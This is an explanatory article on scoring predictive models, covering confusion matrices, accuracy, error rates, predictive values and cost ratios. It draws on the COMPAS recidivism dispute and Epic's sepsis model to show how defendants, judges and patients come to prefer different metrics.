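# Accuracy or false-positive rate: how patients, judges and defendants judge a predictive model, and what follows for fairness

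## The four possible results of a prediction and the numbers that summarise them

A predictive model takes recorded facts about a person and estimates how likely that person is to have some outcome, such as a new arrest within two years or a dangerous infection during a hospital stay. Judges in many parts of the United States see such estimates when they decide whom to release before trial, and hospital staff see them as alerts on a screen. The models make many mistakes, and different kinds of mistake harm different people. A defendant who would not have been arrested again may sit in jail because of a false alarm, while a patient whose infection nobody notices may die. Statisticians have several standard ways to score a model, and the same model can do well on one score and badly on another.

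The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a risk score based largely on a questionnaire, which the company Northpointe (now Equivant) sells to courts. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them had a new arrest within two years. About 60% of those rated higher risk had one, and the share was roughly the same for Black and white defendants. Northpointe argued that the test was unbiased because a high score was equally informative for both groups. ProPublica argued that it was biased because, among defendants who had no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of the white ones. Both sets of figures are correct. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but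 biased from the defendant's.

Hospitals have had a similar argument about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's electronic health record software includes a model that scores each patient's risk. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at their hospital while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert setting, suitable for a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and that a higher setting, with fewer false alarms, would suit attending physicians and nurses. This doesn't answer the complaint about missed cases, since a higher setting can only miss more of them. But Epic had a point about the false alarms, because a specialist team may want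 a volume of alerts that would overwhelm a ward nurse.

### Counting the four results

These models output a probability or a score. To turn it into a yes or a no, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the model flags a person. They must decide, for example, whether a 35% chance of a new arrest counts as high risk. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, calls this choice normative rather than empirical.

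With a threshold in place and the outcome known, every person falls into one of four boxes. Take an invented group of 1,000 defendants, 400 of whom would have a new arrest if the court released them. At a fairly low threshold the model sorts them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest (400) | 280 true positives | 120 false negatives |
| No new arrest (600) | 180 false positives | 420 true negatives |

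Statisticians call this table a confusion matrix. "Positive" means only that the model predicts the outcome in question, even if that prediction is bad for the person, as it is for a defendant.

Now suppose that the court raises the threshold and changes nothing else. True positives fall from 280 to 200 and false positives from 180 to 72. The model now misses 200 people instead of 120, and correctly leaves 528 alone. Five measures summarise the two settings:

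| Measure | Out of | Share | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | everyone | with a correct prediction | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 728 of 1,000 (72.8%) |
| False-positive rate | people with no new arrest | flagged | 180 of 600 (30%) | 72 of 600 (12%) |
| False-negative rate | people with a new arrest | missed | 120 of 400 (30%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Positive predictive value | flagged people | with a new arrest | 280 of 460 (61%) | 200 of 272 (73.5%) |
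| Negative predictive value | people not flagged | with no new arrest | 420 of 540 (78%) | 528 of 728 (72.5%) |

The high threshold is 2.8 points more accurate because the court wrongly flags 108 fewer people and misses 80 more, which makes 28 fewer mistakes in all. That is an improvement only for someone who thinks the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. In *Value Cards* (2020), a classroom kit for teaching the social effects of machine learning, the student who plays a defendant is supposed to want a low false-positive rate, and the students who play community members a low false-negative rate. The defendant would therefore choose the high threshold and the community members the low one, and neither would have a reason to switch because of the accuracy figure.

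Medical papers call two of these quantities sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the test flags, or 1 minus the false-negative rate. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it does not flag, or 1 minus the false-positive rate. *Learnings from the first AI-enabled skin cancer device for primary care* (Venkatesh, Kadakia and Gilbert, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 20.7% for the device DermaSensor, so the device misses fewer than one cancer in twenty and flags about 79% of harmless lesions.

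Most of the confusion about these rates concerns the denominator, given in the column headed "out of". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry defines the false-positive rate as the number of people wrongly flagged out of all the people flagged, which is 1 minus the positive predictive value. At the low threshold above, that quantity is 39%, while the false-positive rate is 30%. ProPublica made a similar mistake when it wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified. The 45% is 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest, whatever their score.

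Confusing the two rates matters because the COMPAS dispute depends on the difference between them. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts for each group. Among defendants who had no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been flagged. Among those flagged, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest. The second gap is much smaller and runs in the opposite direction.

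All these fractions also depend on correct records of the outcome. Nobody can observe whether a defendant in jail would have had a new arrest outside it. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) explains that developers usually leave detained people out of the data for this reason. An arrest is also not the same thing as a crime. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the data will make that group look more criminal than it is, and a flag that the table counts as correct may partly reflect this difference in policing.

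### When the outcome is rare

The problem with accuracy is easiest to see when few people have the outcome. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* (Feufel, Keller and colleagues, 2023) gives a mammogram example in round numbers. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, so it detects 9 of the cancers and misses 1. Its specificity is 91%, so it wrongly flags 89 of the 990 healthy women and clears 901. It is right about 910 of the 1,000 women, an accuracy of 91%.

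A "test" that tells every woman she is healthy is right about 990 of them, so it is 99% accurate, but it misses every cancer. The real test finds nine cancers but also gives 89 false alarms. Its accuracy is lower because accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed cancer as equal mistakes.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Write *b* for the base rate, the share of the group that has the outcome. Then

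accuracy = *b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × specificity.

Accuracy is a weighted average of the model's success rates among people with the outcome and people without it, with weights set by the base rate. When 1% of patients have cancer, the success rate among healthy patients gets 99% of the weight, so a test could go from detecting every cancer to detecting none and lose only one percentage point of accuracy. For the same reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call accuracy a coarse and often misleading measure. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate.

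Models in real use can be less accurate than simply predicting that the event will never happen. COMPAS also produces a score for violent reoffending, which was 70% accurate, calculated from ProPublica's counts. Predicting that no defendant would commit a violent crime would have been 89% accurate. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. At one of them, MetroHealth in Cleveland, 1.8% of the encounters in the analysis involved sepsis. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, the model there is about 95% accurate. Predicting that no patient has sepsis would be 98% accurate but would miss every case, so doctors would not switch the model off because of its lower accuracy.

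Neither error rate should replace accuracy on its own, because each covers only one group of people. The false-positive rate covers only those without the predicted outcome, so a model that flags nobody scores a perfect zero. A model that flags everybody has a false-negative rate of zero for the same reason, and both models are useless. To choose between real models, a person has to say how many false positives are worth accepting to avoid one missed case, a number called the cost ratio.

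The predictive values depend on the base rate too, often more heavily than accuracy does. In the mammogram example the test flags 98 women, 9 of whom have cancer, so the positive predictive value is about 9%. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

positive predictive value = *b* × sensitivity ÷ [*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × false-positive rate].

A woman with a positive result wants this number, but many physicians cannot work it out from percentages. Counts seem to help. Feufel and colleagues gave 577 medical students two problems of this type before any training. About a third solved the one stated in percentages, and 68% solved the one stated in counts. Some of the gap may be due to differences between the problems, since one was about poisonous mushrooms and the other about a choir, but a meta-analysis of 35 earlier articles also suggests that counts help.

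Wong and colleagues' results show that a model can have a lower false-positive rate at one hospital than at another and still have a lower predictive value there, if the base rate is lower. At the 60% setting, the model wrongly flagged about 4% of the encounters without sepsis at MetroHealth and about 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet 20% of the alerts at MetroHealth were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients.

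Researchers often also report the area under the curve, or AUC, which does not depend on any threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the outcome than to a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Since the comparison always pairs one ill person with one healthy person, the rarity of the illness does not affect the AUC. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the same Epic model at the Tufts hospitals near Boston and describes it as excellent. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model produced six false alerts for every true one.

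A correction to ProPublica's data illustrates the same point. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a processing error that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changed the false-positive rate, the false-negative rate or overall accuracy, but it did change the predictive values. If the error rates stay where ProPublica had them, the corrected base rate lowers the positive predictive value from 61% to about 52%. Accuracy stays near 65% because COMPAS is right about 68% of defendants with no new arrest and 63% of the others, so changing the proportions of the two groups has little effect on the average.

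### "Positive" and "accuracy"

The word "positive" regularly misleads people, because whoever sets up the problem decides which outcome gets the label. In Mitchell and colleagues' bail example the positive outcome is a new arrest, and in their lending example it is repaying the loan. A false positive in the bail example is therefore someone the judge detains who would not have been arrested again, while in the lending example it is a borrower who defaults, so the bank loses money. The lending counterpart of the needlessly detained defendant is a false negative, an applicant who was refused a loan but would have repaid it.

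*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes that a qualified job applicant may care most about the true-positive rate, the chance that a qualified person gets the job. Such an applicant wants to avoid being turned down by mistake, just as a defendant who wants a low false-positive rate wants to avoid being locked up by mistake. The rates differ because a positive prediction helps the applicant but harms the defendant.

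The labels also cause confusion in discussions of fairness. A fairness criterion specifies which number must be equal across groups for a model to count as fair. The University of Toronto's *Fairness in Machine Learning* lecture notes use "equal opportunity" to mean equal false-positive rates, while Mitchell and colleagues use it to mean equal true-positive rates. The two usages agree only if we relabel the bail example so that staying out of trouble is the positive outcome. It is therefore safer to ask which error harms which people than to rely on the name.

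"Accuracy" causes more confusion, because people arguing with each other often use it in different senses. Strictly, it is the share of all predictions that are correct, but in the COMPAS debate it has often meant the positive predictive value. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that began the dispute, described the score as "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", citing the fact that 61% of the people flagged had a new arrest. But a court that flagged defendants by tossing a coin would get a predictive value equal to the base rate, which was 45% in ProPublica's data. The figure to compare with the coin's 50% is overall accuracy, which was 65%.

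Legal scholars use "accuracy" loosely too. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman uses "equal predictive accuracy" for the property that a score means the same thing in each group, which is a matter of predictive value. ProPublica's technical account uses "predictive accuracy" for concordance, a close relative of the AUC that measures how often the score correctly ranks two defendants by risk.

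These measures are not interchangeable, even for a single model and a single set of defendants. On ProPublica's counts, 67% of predictions were correct for white defendants and 64% for Black defendants. The positive predictive value was 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. Concordance was 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. COMPAS was thus more accurate for white defendants by the first measure, more accurate for Black defendants by the second, and about equally accurate for both by the third.

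## From a person's stake to a preferred metric

Which of these numbers matters to someone depends on what they already know when they ask how good the model is, and on how bad each kind of mistake would be for them.

### What the person already knows

At the low threshold in the example of 1,000 defendants, the model flags 460 people, 180 of them wrongly. Suppose one of the flagged defendants comes before a judge. She knows that the model flagged him, but not what he would do if released. As far as she can tell, he could be any of the 460, so the flag has a 61% chance of being right (the positive predictive value) and a 39% chance of being wrong.

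A defendant may be certain, before seeing his score, that he would have no new arrest. The model flags 180 of the 600 people who would have no new arrest, so he faces a 30% chance of a wrong flag, which is the false-positive rate. The judge is worried about the same 180 people, but they make up 39% of her group and 30% of his.

A less confident defendant, who has no idea whether he would have a new arrest, can only estimate his chance of a wrong flag from all 1,000 defendants. That chance is 18%. If the model then flags him, and he still knows no more about himself than the judge does, the chance that the flag is wrong rises to 39%, even though the model hasn't changed.

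The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in his tutorial *21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics* (2018), matched people with metrics in much this way. Julia Stoyanovich, in *Responsible Data Science*, a university lecture, adapts his slide on the COMPAS dispute, which gives each of three parties a question. The metric follows from the question:

| Who asks | Question | Metric |
|---|---|---|
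| Decision-maker | Of the people I labelled high-risk, how many will reoffend? | Positive predictive value |
| Defendant | How likely is the model to label me high-risk by mistake? | False-positive rate |
| Society | Is the selected group demographically balanced? | Share of each group that the model selects |

The defendant's row is right only for a defendant who assumes he would not be arrested again. A less confident defendant could word the question the same way, but the answer would be 18%. Society's row depends on what the selection is for. The slide's instruction to students is to think of "positive interventions", such as places on a programme that people want to join. The community members in *Value Cards*, who are supposed to want a low false-negative rate, are thinking about crime.

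These questions are also a poor guide to choosing between models. Raising the threshold in the example improves both the predictive value and the false-positive rate, so a judge and a defendant who each looked only at the metric in their own row would both choose the high threshold. Many judges would hesitate, because at that setting the model misses 80 more people who would have a new arrest, and neither metric counts them. A judge needs the predictive value to know what one flag means, but to choose a threshold she also has to decide how bad a missed case is.

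### How much each mistake costs

Let a false positive cost 1 unit and a missed case cost *W* units, so that *W* is the cost ratio. Correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose that a defendant has a probability *p* of a new arrest. If the court flags him, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*. If the court doesn't flag him, it makes a mistake with probability *p*, and the expected cost is *W* × *p*. Flagging him is the cheaper choice when

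*W* × *p* > 1 − *p*, which is the same as *p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *W*).

Someone who thinks a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm should therefore flag everyone whose risk is above 9%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a missed case, *W* is 0.1 and the threshold is 91%.

Medicine has its own version of this rule, the treatment threshold of Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* sets it out with four utilities, for treating and not treating a person who is ill and a person who is healthy. The threshold is the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected utility. Here *W* is the benefit of treating someone who is ill, divided by the harm of treating someone who is healthy.

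The rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 35% of the people with a predicted risk of 35% go on to have the outcome. If only 20% do, a court that flags everyone above a predicted 35% is using a lower threshold than it intends.

In the example, moving from the high threshold to the low one flags another 188 defendants, of whom 108 would have no new arrest and 80 would have one. The move therefore adds 108 false positives and avoids 80 false negatives, each of which counts *W* times as much as a false positive. It is worth making if *W* exceeds 108 ÷ 80, or 1.35. The formula gives the same answer, because about 43% of the 188 would have a new arrest, and 43% is above 1 ÷ (1 + *W*) when *W* is above 1.35.

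Adding two crude policies, flagging nobody and flagging everybody, shows how far the choice depends on *W*. The table gives the total cost of all mistakes, with the cheapest policy in bold:

| Policy | *W* = 0.1 | *W* = 1 | *W* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | **40** | 400 | 4,000 |
| High threshold | 92 | **272** | 2,072 |
| Low threshold | 192 | 300 | 1,380 |
| Flag everybody | 600 | 600 | **600** |

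With *W* at 10, locking up all 1,000 defendants is better than using the model at either setting, and with *W* at 0.1, releasing them all is best. The low threshold is the best of the four policies only when *W* is between 1.35 and 3.5. A court with more extreme views could still benefit from the model, but would need a threshold much lower or much higher than these two.

The middle column, where *W* is 1, counts all mistakes equally, so minimising cost there is the same as choosing the most accurate model. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) give a proof of this in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* and argue that equal weights are rarely justified. In sentencing, equal weights treat wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which most legal and ethical traditions reject.

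Their other example is prostate cancer, where a missed case may kill and unnecessary treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. They say that accuracy implicitly treats the dysfunction as half as bad as death. The figure is half because, in their model, treatment also harms patients who do have cancer. If the harm of death is 1 and the harm of treatment is *c*, missing a cancer does 1 − *c* more harm than treating it, and treating a healthy man does *c* more harm than not treating him. Accuracy counts these two mistakes equally, which implies that *c* is one half. Few patients would agree to exactly that figure, and some would put it higher and others lower.

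Accuracy is still popular. Flores and colleagues used a language model to go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric for this kind of model, with a share above 50%, at the machine-learning conference ICML and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. The AUC was more common at CHIL, a health conference.

People often have only a rough idea of their own *W*, so one remedy is to average the harm from a model's errors over many thresholds. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0), in effect averages over every threshold from 0% to 100%. Medical statisticians have objected that this includes values of *W* that no clinician would accept. Flores and colleagues therefore propose averaging only over a plausible range, such as thresholds from 5% to 20%, which covers everyone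 who thinks a missed case is between 4 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

### What a flag does to the person it is about

So far we have considered only the decision-maker's losses. The decision subject, the person the prediction is about, also has gains and losses, and they can follow a very different pattern. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, use a separate table of values for each side. They require the decision-maker to always prefer a correct decision to a mistake, so the decision-maker must prefer flagging the person if the outcome is going to happen and not flagging them otherwise. They place no such condition on the decision subject.

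The patient's values in the table below come from Wilms and Heitz, who have in mind a treatment that can save an ill person's life but causes severe side effects in a healthy person. The defendant's values are based on the simple assumption that detention is a loss of 1 for him, whatever he would have done if released.

| Result | Patient whom a flag sends for treatment | Defendant whom a flag sends to jail |
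|---|---|---|
| True positive | +1 | −1 |
| False positive | −1 | −1 |
| False negative | 0 | 0 |
| True negative | 0 | 0 |

The patient gains 1 from treatment if she is ill and loses 1 if she is not. Her *W* is therefore 1, and she should want the treatment whenever she is more likely than not to be ill. Both mistakes hurt her, since she loses the benefit of treatment if her illness is missed and suffers the side effects needlessly if the model raises a false alarm. She may weigh the mistakes differently from her doctor, but they both want the model to be right.

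The defendant has no such threshold. He loses 1 by being in jail whether or not he would have had a new arrest, so he is better off without the flag at every level of risk. In the example, he prefers the high threshold, which flags 272 people, to the low one, which flags 460, and he would prefer a broken model that flags nobody to either.

A patient's threshold depends on her circumstances. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, imagine a new cancer drug and a model that predicts which patients can take it without side effects. Over the following year, an untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 years of healthy life. A treated patient loses nothing if she has no side effects and 0.8 years if she has them. Taking the drug could therefore gain her 0.4 years or lose her 0.4, so she should take it if her chance of avoiding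 side effects is above 50%. If milder side effects reduced the 0.8 loss to 0.6, she could still gain 0.4 but lose only 0.2. Her *W* would be 2, and her threshold would drop to 33%. In the original example, the hospital also treats patients above 50%, because the drug and the care for side effects are expensive. If it kept that rule when side effects were milder, it would turn away patients with a chance between 33% and 50%, even though they should take the drug.

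Baumann and colleagues also noticed that the standard metrics are averages of tables like these. To get a metric, one assigns a value to each of the four results and then takes the average over some group of people. Wilms and Heitz work through the algebra, and the example gives the following figures at the low threshold:

| Metric | Value of each result | Average over | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
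| Flag rate | 1 if flagged, 0 if not | everyone | 46% |
| False-positive rate | 1 if flagged, 0 if not | people with no new arrest | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 1 if flagged, 0 if not | people with a new arrest | 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 1 if there is a new arrest, 0 if not | flagged people | 61% |
| Accuracy | 1 if correct, 0 if mistaken | everyone | 70% |

The values in the second column are the weights given to the results, and the group in the third column represents what the person takes as given. The first three metrics use the same values. The defendant's values are the same but with the sign reversed, because he cares only about whether the model flags him. His chance of being flagged is 46% if he knows nothing about his own future, 30% if he is sure he would have no new arrest, and 70% if he is sure he would have one.

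This defendant's loss from being flagged doesn't depend on the predictive value. Flagged defendants lose 1 on average, whether the model was right about all of them or none. He might cite a low predictive value in court, but jail is just as bad for him either way. The predictive value matters a great deal to a flagged patient, because it is the probability that the treatment will help rather than harm her.

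### What a defendant wants and what he can complain about

Narayanan's table gives the defendant the false-positive rate, but self-interest alone would usually lead him to the flag rate. When a court moves the threshold of a single model, both rates fall or rise together and the difference doesn't matter. It does matter when the court has to choose between two models. Suppose that these two, again invented, are on offer for the same 1,000 defendants:

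| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would have a new arrest (of 400) | 240 | 110 |
| Flagged, would have no new arrest (of 600) | 60 | 90 |
| Flag rate | 30% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 15% |

Model B leads to fewer jailings than model A but more needless ones. A defendant who knows nothing about his own future should pick B, because it gives him a 20% chance of jail instead of 30%. One who is sure he would be arrested again has an even stronger reason to pick B, because his chance of jail is 27.5% under B and 60% under A. Only a defendant who is fairly confident of staying out of trouble should prefer A. If he estimates his risk of a new arrest as *q*, his chance of jail is 10% + 50% × *q* under A and 15% + 12.5% × *q* under B, so A is better for him when *q* is below about 13%, compared with a group average of 40%.

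Most of these defendants would therefore vote for the model with the higher false-positive rate. It still makes sense for them to talk about the false-positive rate in public, because it corresponds to a complaint that other people have reason to take seriously. The 60 or 90 people who would not have had a new arrest can say that the court detained them because of a false prediction. A defendant who would have had one can't make that complaint, though he may hate being in jail.

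Baumann and colleagues use the term "claim differentiator" for the feature that determines which people have an equal moral claim to a benefit. A metric built on it averages only over people with the same claim. Using the false-positive rate implies that only defendants who would have no new arrest belong in the comparison, because they have a claim not to be flagged, whereas using the flag rate gives all defendants the same claim. The choice between these metrics is a moral judgement about whose wishes count, because all defendants want the same thing. How much weight this complaint deserves is open to dispute.

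A detained defendant can also seldom show that the complaint applies to him, because nobody sees what he would have done if released. He can cite the model's false-positive rate if someone has managed to estimate it, but that rate doesn't show whether the model was wrong about him. A patient is often in a better position, because a biopsy can show that the alarm was false.

### Stake or job title

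Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call a prediction "polar" if one end of the scale is always better for the person concerned. A recidivism score is polar because a defendant always does better with a lower one. Most diagnosis is non-polar, since the patient and the clinician both want an accurate estimate to weigh benefits against harms. This distinction is better than simply assuming that patients want correct predictions and defendants want few flags.

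But Paulus and Kent also find polar predictions in medicine. If a hospital uses a score to decide who gets a scarce organ or a place in intensive care, every patient who could benefit wants a high score, accurate or not. If the score helps decide whom to quarantine or commit to a psychiatric ward against their will, the people being scored want a low one, as a defendant does. A patient waiting for a liver gains from any positive prediction, so her legitimate complaint is about false negatives, where people who needed the organ didn't get it.

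A defendant could stand to gain and lose in the same way as a patient. If a flag led to a place in a drug treatment programme that helped the people who needed it and wasted everyone else's time, he would have a reason to want the model to be right about him.

Decision-makers don't have a fixed metric either. A judge who expects newspapers to blame her when a released defendant commits a crime will want a high negative predictive value, meaning that few of the people the model did not flag are arrested again. A judge whose county jail is overcrowded may care more about how many of the people in it need to be there. Clinicians change metrics from one task to the next, and may do so with a single patient. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a guide to choosing between metrics, recommends sensitivity for a screening test, where missed cases are harmful, and positive predictive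 value for a confirmatory test, where false alarms are harmful.

Two people in the same role can also differ in how much they stand to lose. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, point out that turning down a qualified applicant for a job or a loan may harm someone with few other opportunities more than someone with savings and connections. They model society as a third party, a "social planner", whose utility depends on how decision subjects' gains and losses are spread across groups. The planner's preferences depend on a theory of justice, for example on whether making the groups equal matters more than helping the worst-off group. So "society" in Narayanan's table doesn't determine a metric until someone chooses such a theory.

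All of this suggests that a person's stake, rather than their job title, determines which metric they prefer. Their stake is what each of the four results would do to them, and what they know when they ask determines which group they average over. If this hypothesis is right, changing what a flag leads to should change people's preferred metric even when their role stays the same. Asking people to imagine being a judge or a defendant should make little difference unless it also changes what they think they stand to lose.

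## Recidivism prediction: defendants, judges and the public

Bail is a good test of that idea because a single decision affects the people involved in very different ways. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home on a promise to return to court, must first deposit money (cash bail), or must stay in jail until trial. Defendants who can't pay cash bail also stay in jail. The law presumes every defendant innocent at this stage. If the judge has a risk score, a high score serves as advice to be strict.

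### What each party stands to lose

| Result | Defendant | Possible victim | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained, would have offended | Jail | Escapes the crime | Gets no credit, because nothing happens |
| Detained, would not have offended | Jail | Gains nothing | Gets no blame, because nothing happens |
| Released, offends | Freedom until the next arrest | Suffers the crime | Takes the blame |
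| Released, does not offend | Freedom | Unharmed | Gets little notice |

Even a short stay in jail can do damage. In *Research roundup*, a review for the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, Nam-Sonenstein (2024) reports that detention immediately disrupts a person's ability to work, and argues that it leads to more crime and more missed court dates than release does. An advocacy group has reason to choose evidence that supports its position. But if the review is even partly right, "gains nothing" in the second row understates the harm of detention, because jail would lead some otherwise harmless defendants to commit crimes against other people.

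Detention can also lead to false convictions. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2016), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, point out that innocent people jailed on minor charges may plead guilty to get out. Fighting the charge could keep them in jail longer than the sentence itself would.

The table has no column for the public because members of the public have different stakes. They include people who fear crime, taxpayers who pay for the jail, and the families of victims and of detainees.

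### The mistake that nobody sees

When a released defendant commits a serious crime, the victim and the police know about it, and the court file shows which judge released him. When a judge detains someone who would have stayed out of trouble, no event reveals the mistake, and the defendant can't prove there was one.

Suppose that the court in the example of 1,000 defendants detains everyone the model flags. At the low threshold it makes 300 mistakes, releasing 120 people who go on to have a new arrest and detaining 180 who would not have had one. Only the 120 mistaken releases ever come to light. At the high threshold the court makes fewer mistakes, 272, but 200 of them are visible. A judge who went by the mistakes she could see would think the low threshold much better, and detaining all 1,000 defendants better still, since that leaves no visible mistakes. She could reach this view without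 fearing blame, because the only mistakes she can learn about from experience are releases.

The public may have a similar bias. Rude and Shaddy (2024), in *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, asked 150 people about a policy for punishing wrongdoers that involved two mistakes. Ten people would be punished undeservedly, and ten who deserved punishment would escape it. Respondents could correct only one of these mistakes. About half were told that the policy was still being designed, and 60% of them chose to stop the ten from escaping. The others were told that the mistakes had already happened, and only 29% of them chose to punish the ten who had escaped. The gap was wider, 53% against 13%, in a second experiment that asked 455 people about everyday cases such as insurance surcharges for unsafe drivers. A later experiment suggested that people find it easier to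 picture the innocent victims once the mistakes have happened, which may explain the gap.

A wrongful conviction can reach this second stage, because an appeal court sometimes overturns it and newspapers print a photograph, but a needless detention almost never does. If the finding carries over to bail, which Rude and Shaddy didn't test, the public almost always judges bail policy at the first stage, when people are harsher.

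Detention also distorts the data, because no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Mitchell and colleagues explained that developers usually leave detained people out of the data. Recording them as having no new arrest would be worse, since people in jail have little opportunity to be arrested. If a county's judges detained nearly everyone with three earlier convictions, such people would then wrongly appear to be low-risk in its data.

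Leaving detainees out can also bias a model's risk estimates, because judges notice things that are missing from the data, such as a sister in the courtroom who offers the defendant a place to stay. If judges use this knowledge well, they release the less risky people at each level of recorded risk, and a model trained on those people will underestimate how risky the detainees are. If judges use it badly, the model could overestimate that risk. A bail tool's false-positive rate therefore depends on assumptions about what detainees would have done if released.

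Guilty pleas add to the distortion, because earlier convictions raise many risk scores. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail will look riskier if he is arrested again, which can lead to another needless detention.

### How many false alarms for one missed case?

Someone still has to choose a cost ratio, meaning how many false positives to accept to avoid one false negative. Researchers asked 575 Americans to choose one in a survey experiment that randomly varied the seriousness of the offence and the stage of the criminal process. On the whole, respondents accepted more false positives than false negatives, but fewer than existing risk tools produce. Their answers depended on the seriousness of the offence, as one would expect, but also on how good they were with numbers. The second result is more worrying. A moral view about jail shouldn't depend on arithmetic, so some respondents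 probably didn't understand the ratios.

Officials choose the ratio of false positives to missed cases in some existing tools. Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has built several of these tools with colleagues, including one for Philadelphia's probation department. His team asks the agency how many false positives it would accept to avoid one missed case, then adjusts the model to roughly match the answer. If officials say ten, the model should make about ten false positives for every missed case.

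Stating how much weight to give false positives and missed cases is better than letting the software weigh them equally by default, and outsiders can at least dispute a stated number. But the officials who choose the number are often the ones who take the blame for missed cases, and the procedure doesn't require them to consult anyone the model might flag.

Berk and two colleagues used this approach to forecast domestic violence, with data on more than 28,000 arraignments. The model classed a defendant as a good risk only when the evidence was very strong. When it predicted no new arrest for domestic violence within two years, it was right about 90% of the time. Of the defendants magistrates had actually released, about 80% had no such arrest. The model improves the negative predictive value, but that value doesn't show how many harmless people a magistrate would have to detain to achieve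 it.

The ratio of false positives to missed cases in a finished table is a different quantity from the number of extra false positives someone would accept to avoid one more missed case. At the low threshold in the example, there are 180 false positives and 120 missed cases, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Among the four policies compared earlier, a court with a *W* of 1.5 would choose this threshold, but so would a court with a *W* of 3. Matching the ratio to the number that officials gave therefore doesn't guarantee the threshold that best fits their preference.

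Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, write the costs into a formula instead. They would have developers minimise

α × false-negative rate + β × false-positive rate,

averaged over demographic groups according to their size, while keeping the groups' false-negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. For cancer screening they suggest that α should be far more than ten times β. For criminal justice they give no figure, and call the balance "inherently vague and tough".

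The weights in this formula apply to error rates, but an official might read them as weights on individual errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 defendants would have a new arrest for violence. One more missed case raises the false-negative rate by 1/50, whereas one more false positive raises the false-positive rate by only 1/950. If α is ten times β, one missed case therefore counts as much as 190 false positives. An official who wanted one missed case to count as much as ten false positives would have to set α at about half of β.

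The tolerance also limits only how far groups can differ in missed cases. They could still differ widely in the share of their harmless members that the model flags, which was ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS.

### Jail compared with crime

Berk's officials and the 575 survey respondents were choosing ratios for other people. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked respondents to imagine both harms happening to themselves. Would they rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary? Stevenson described the design on University of Virginia School of Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a podcast. Respondents first made a few either-or choices between a crime and various lengths of time in jail, and then said how much jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. These were the median answers:

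| Crime | Equally bad time in jail |
|---|---|
| Burglary | 1 day |
| Robbery | 3 days |
| Aggravated assault | 1 month |

Stevenson and Mayson turn these exchange rates into a rule for detention by starting from American constitutional law, which allows detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the individual's interest in liberty. They take this to mean that detention must prevent more harm than it causes. They add that a court may not discount the detainee's suffering, because the law forbids punishing someone who is still awaiting trial.

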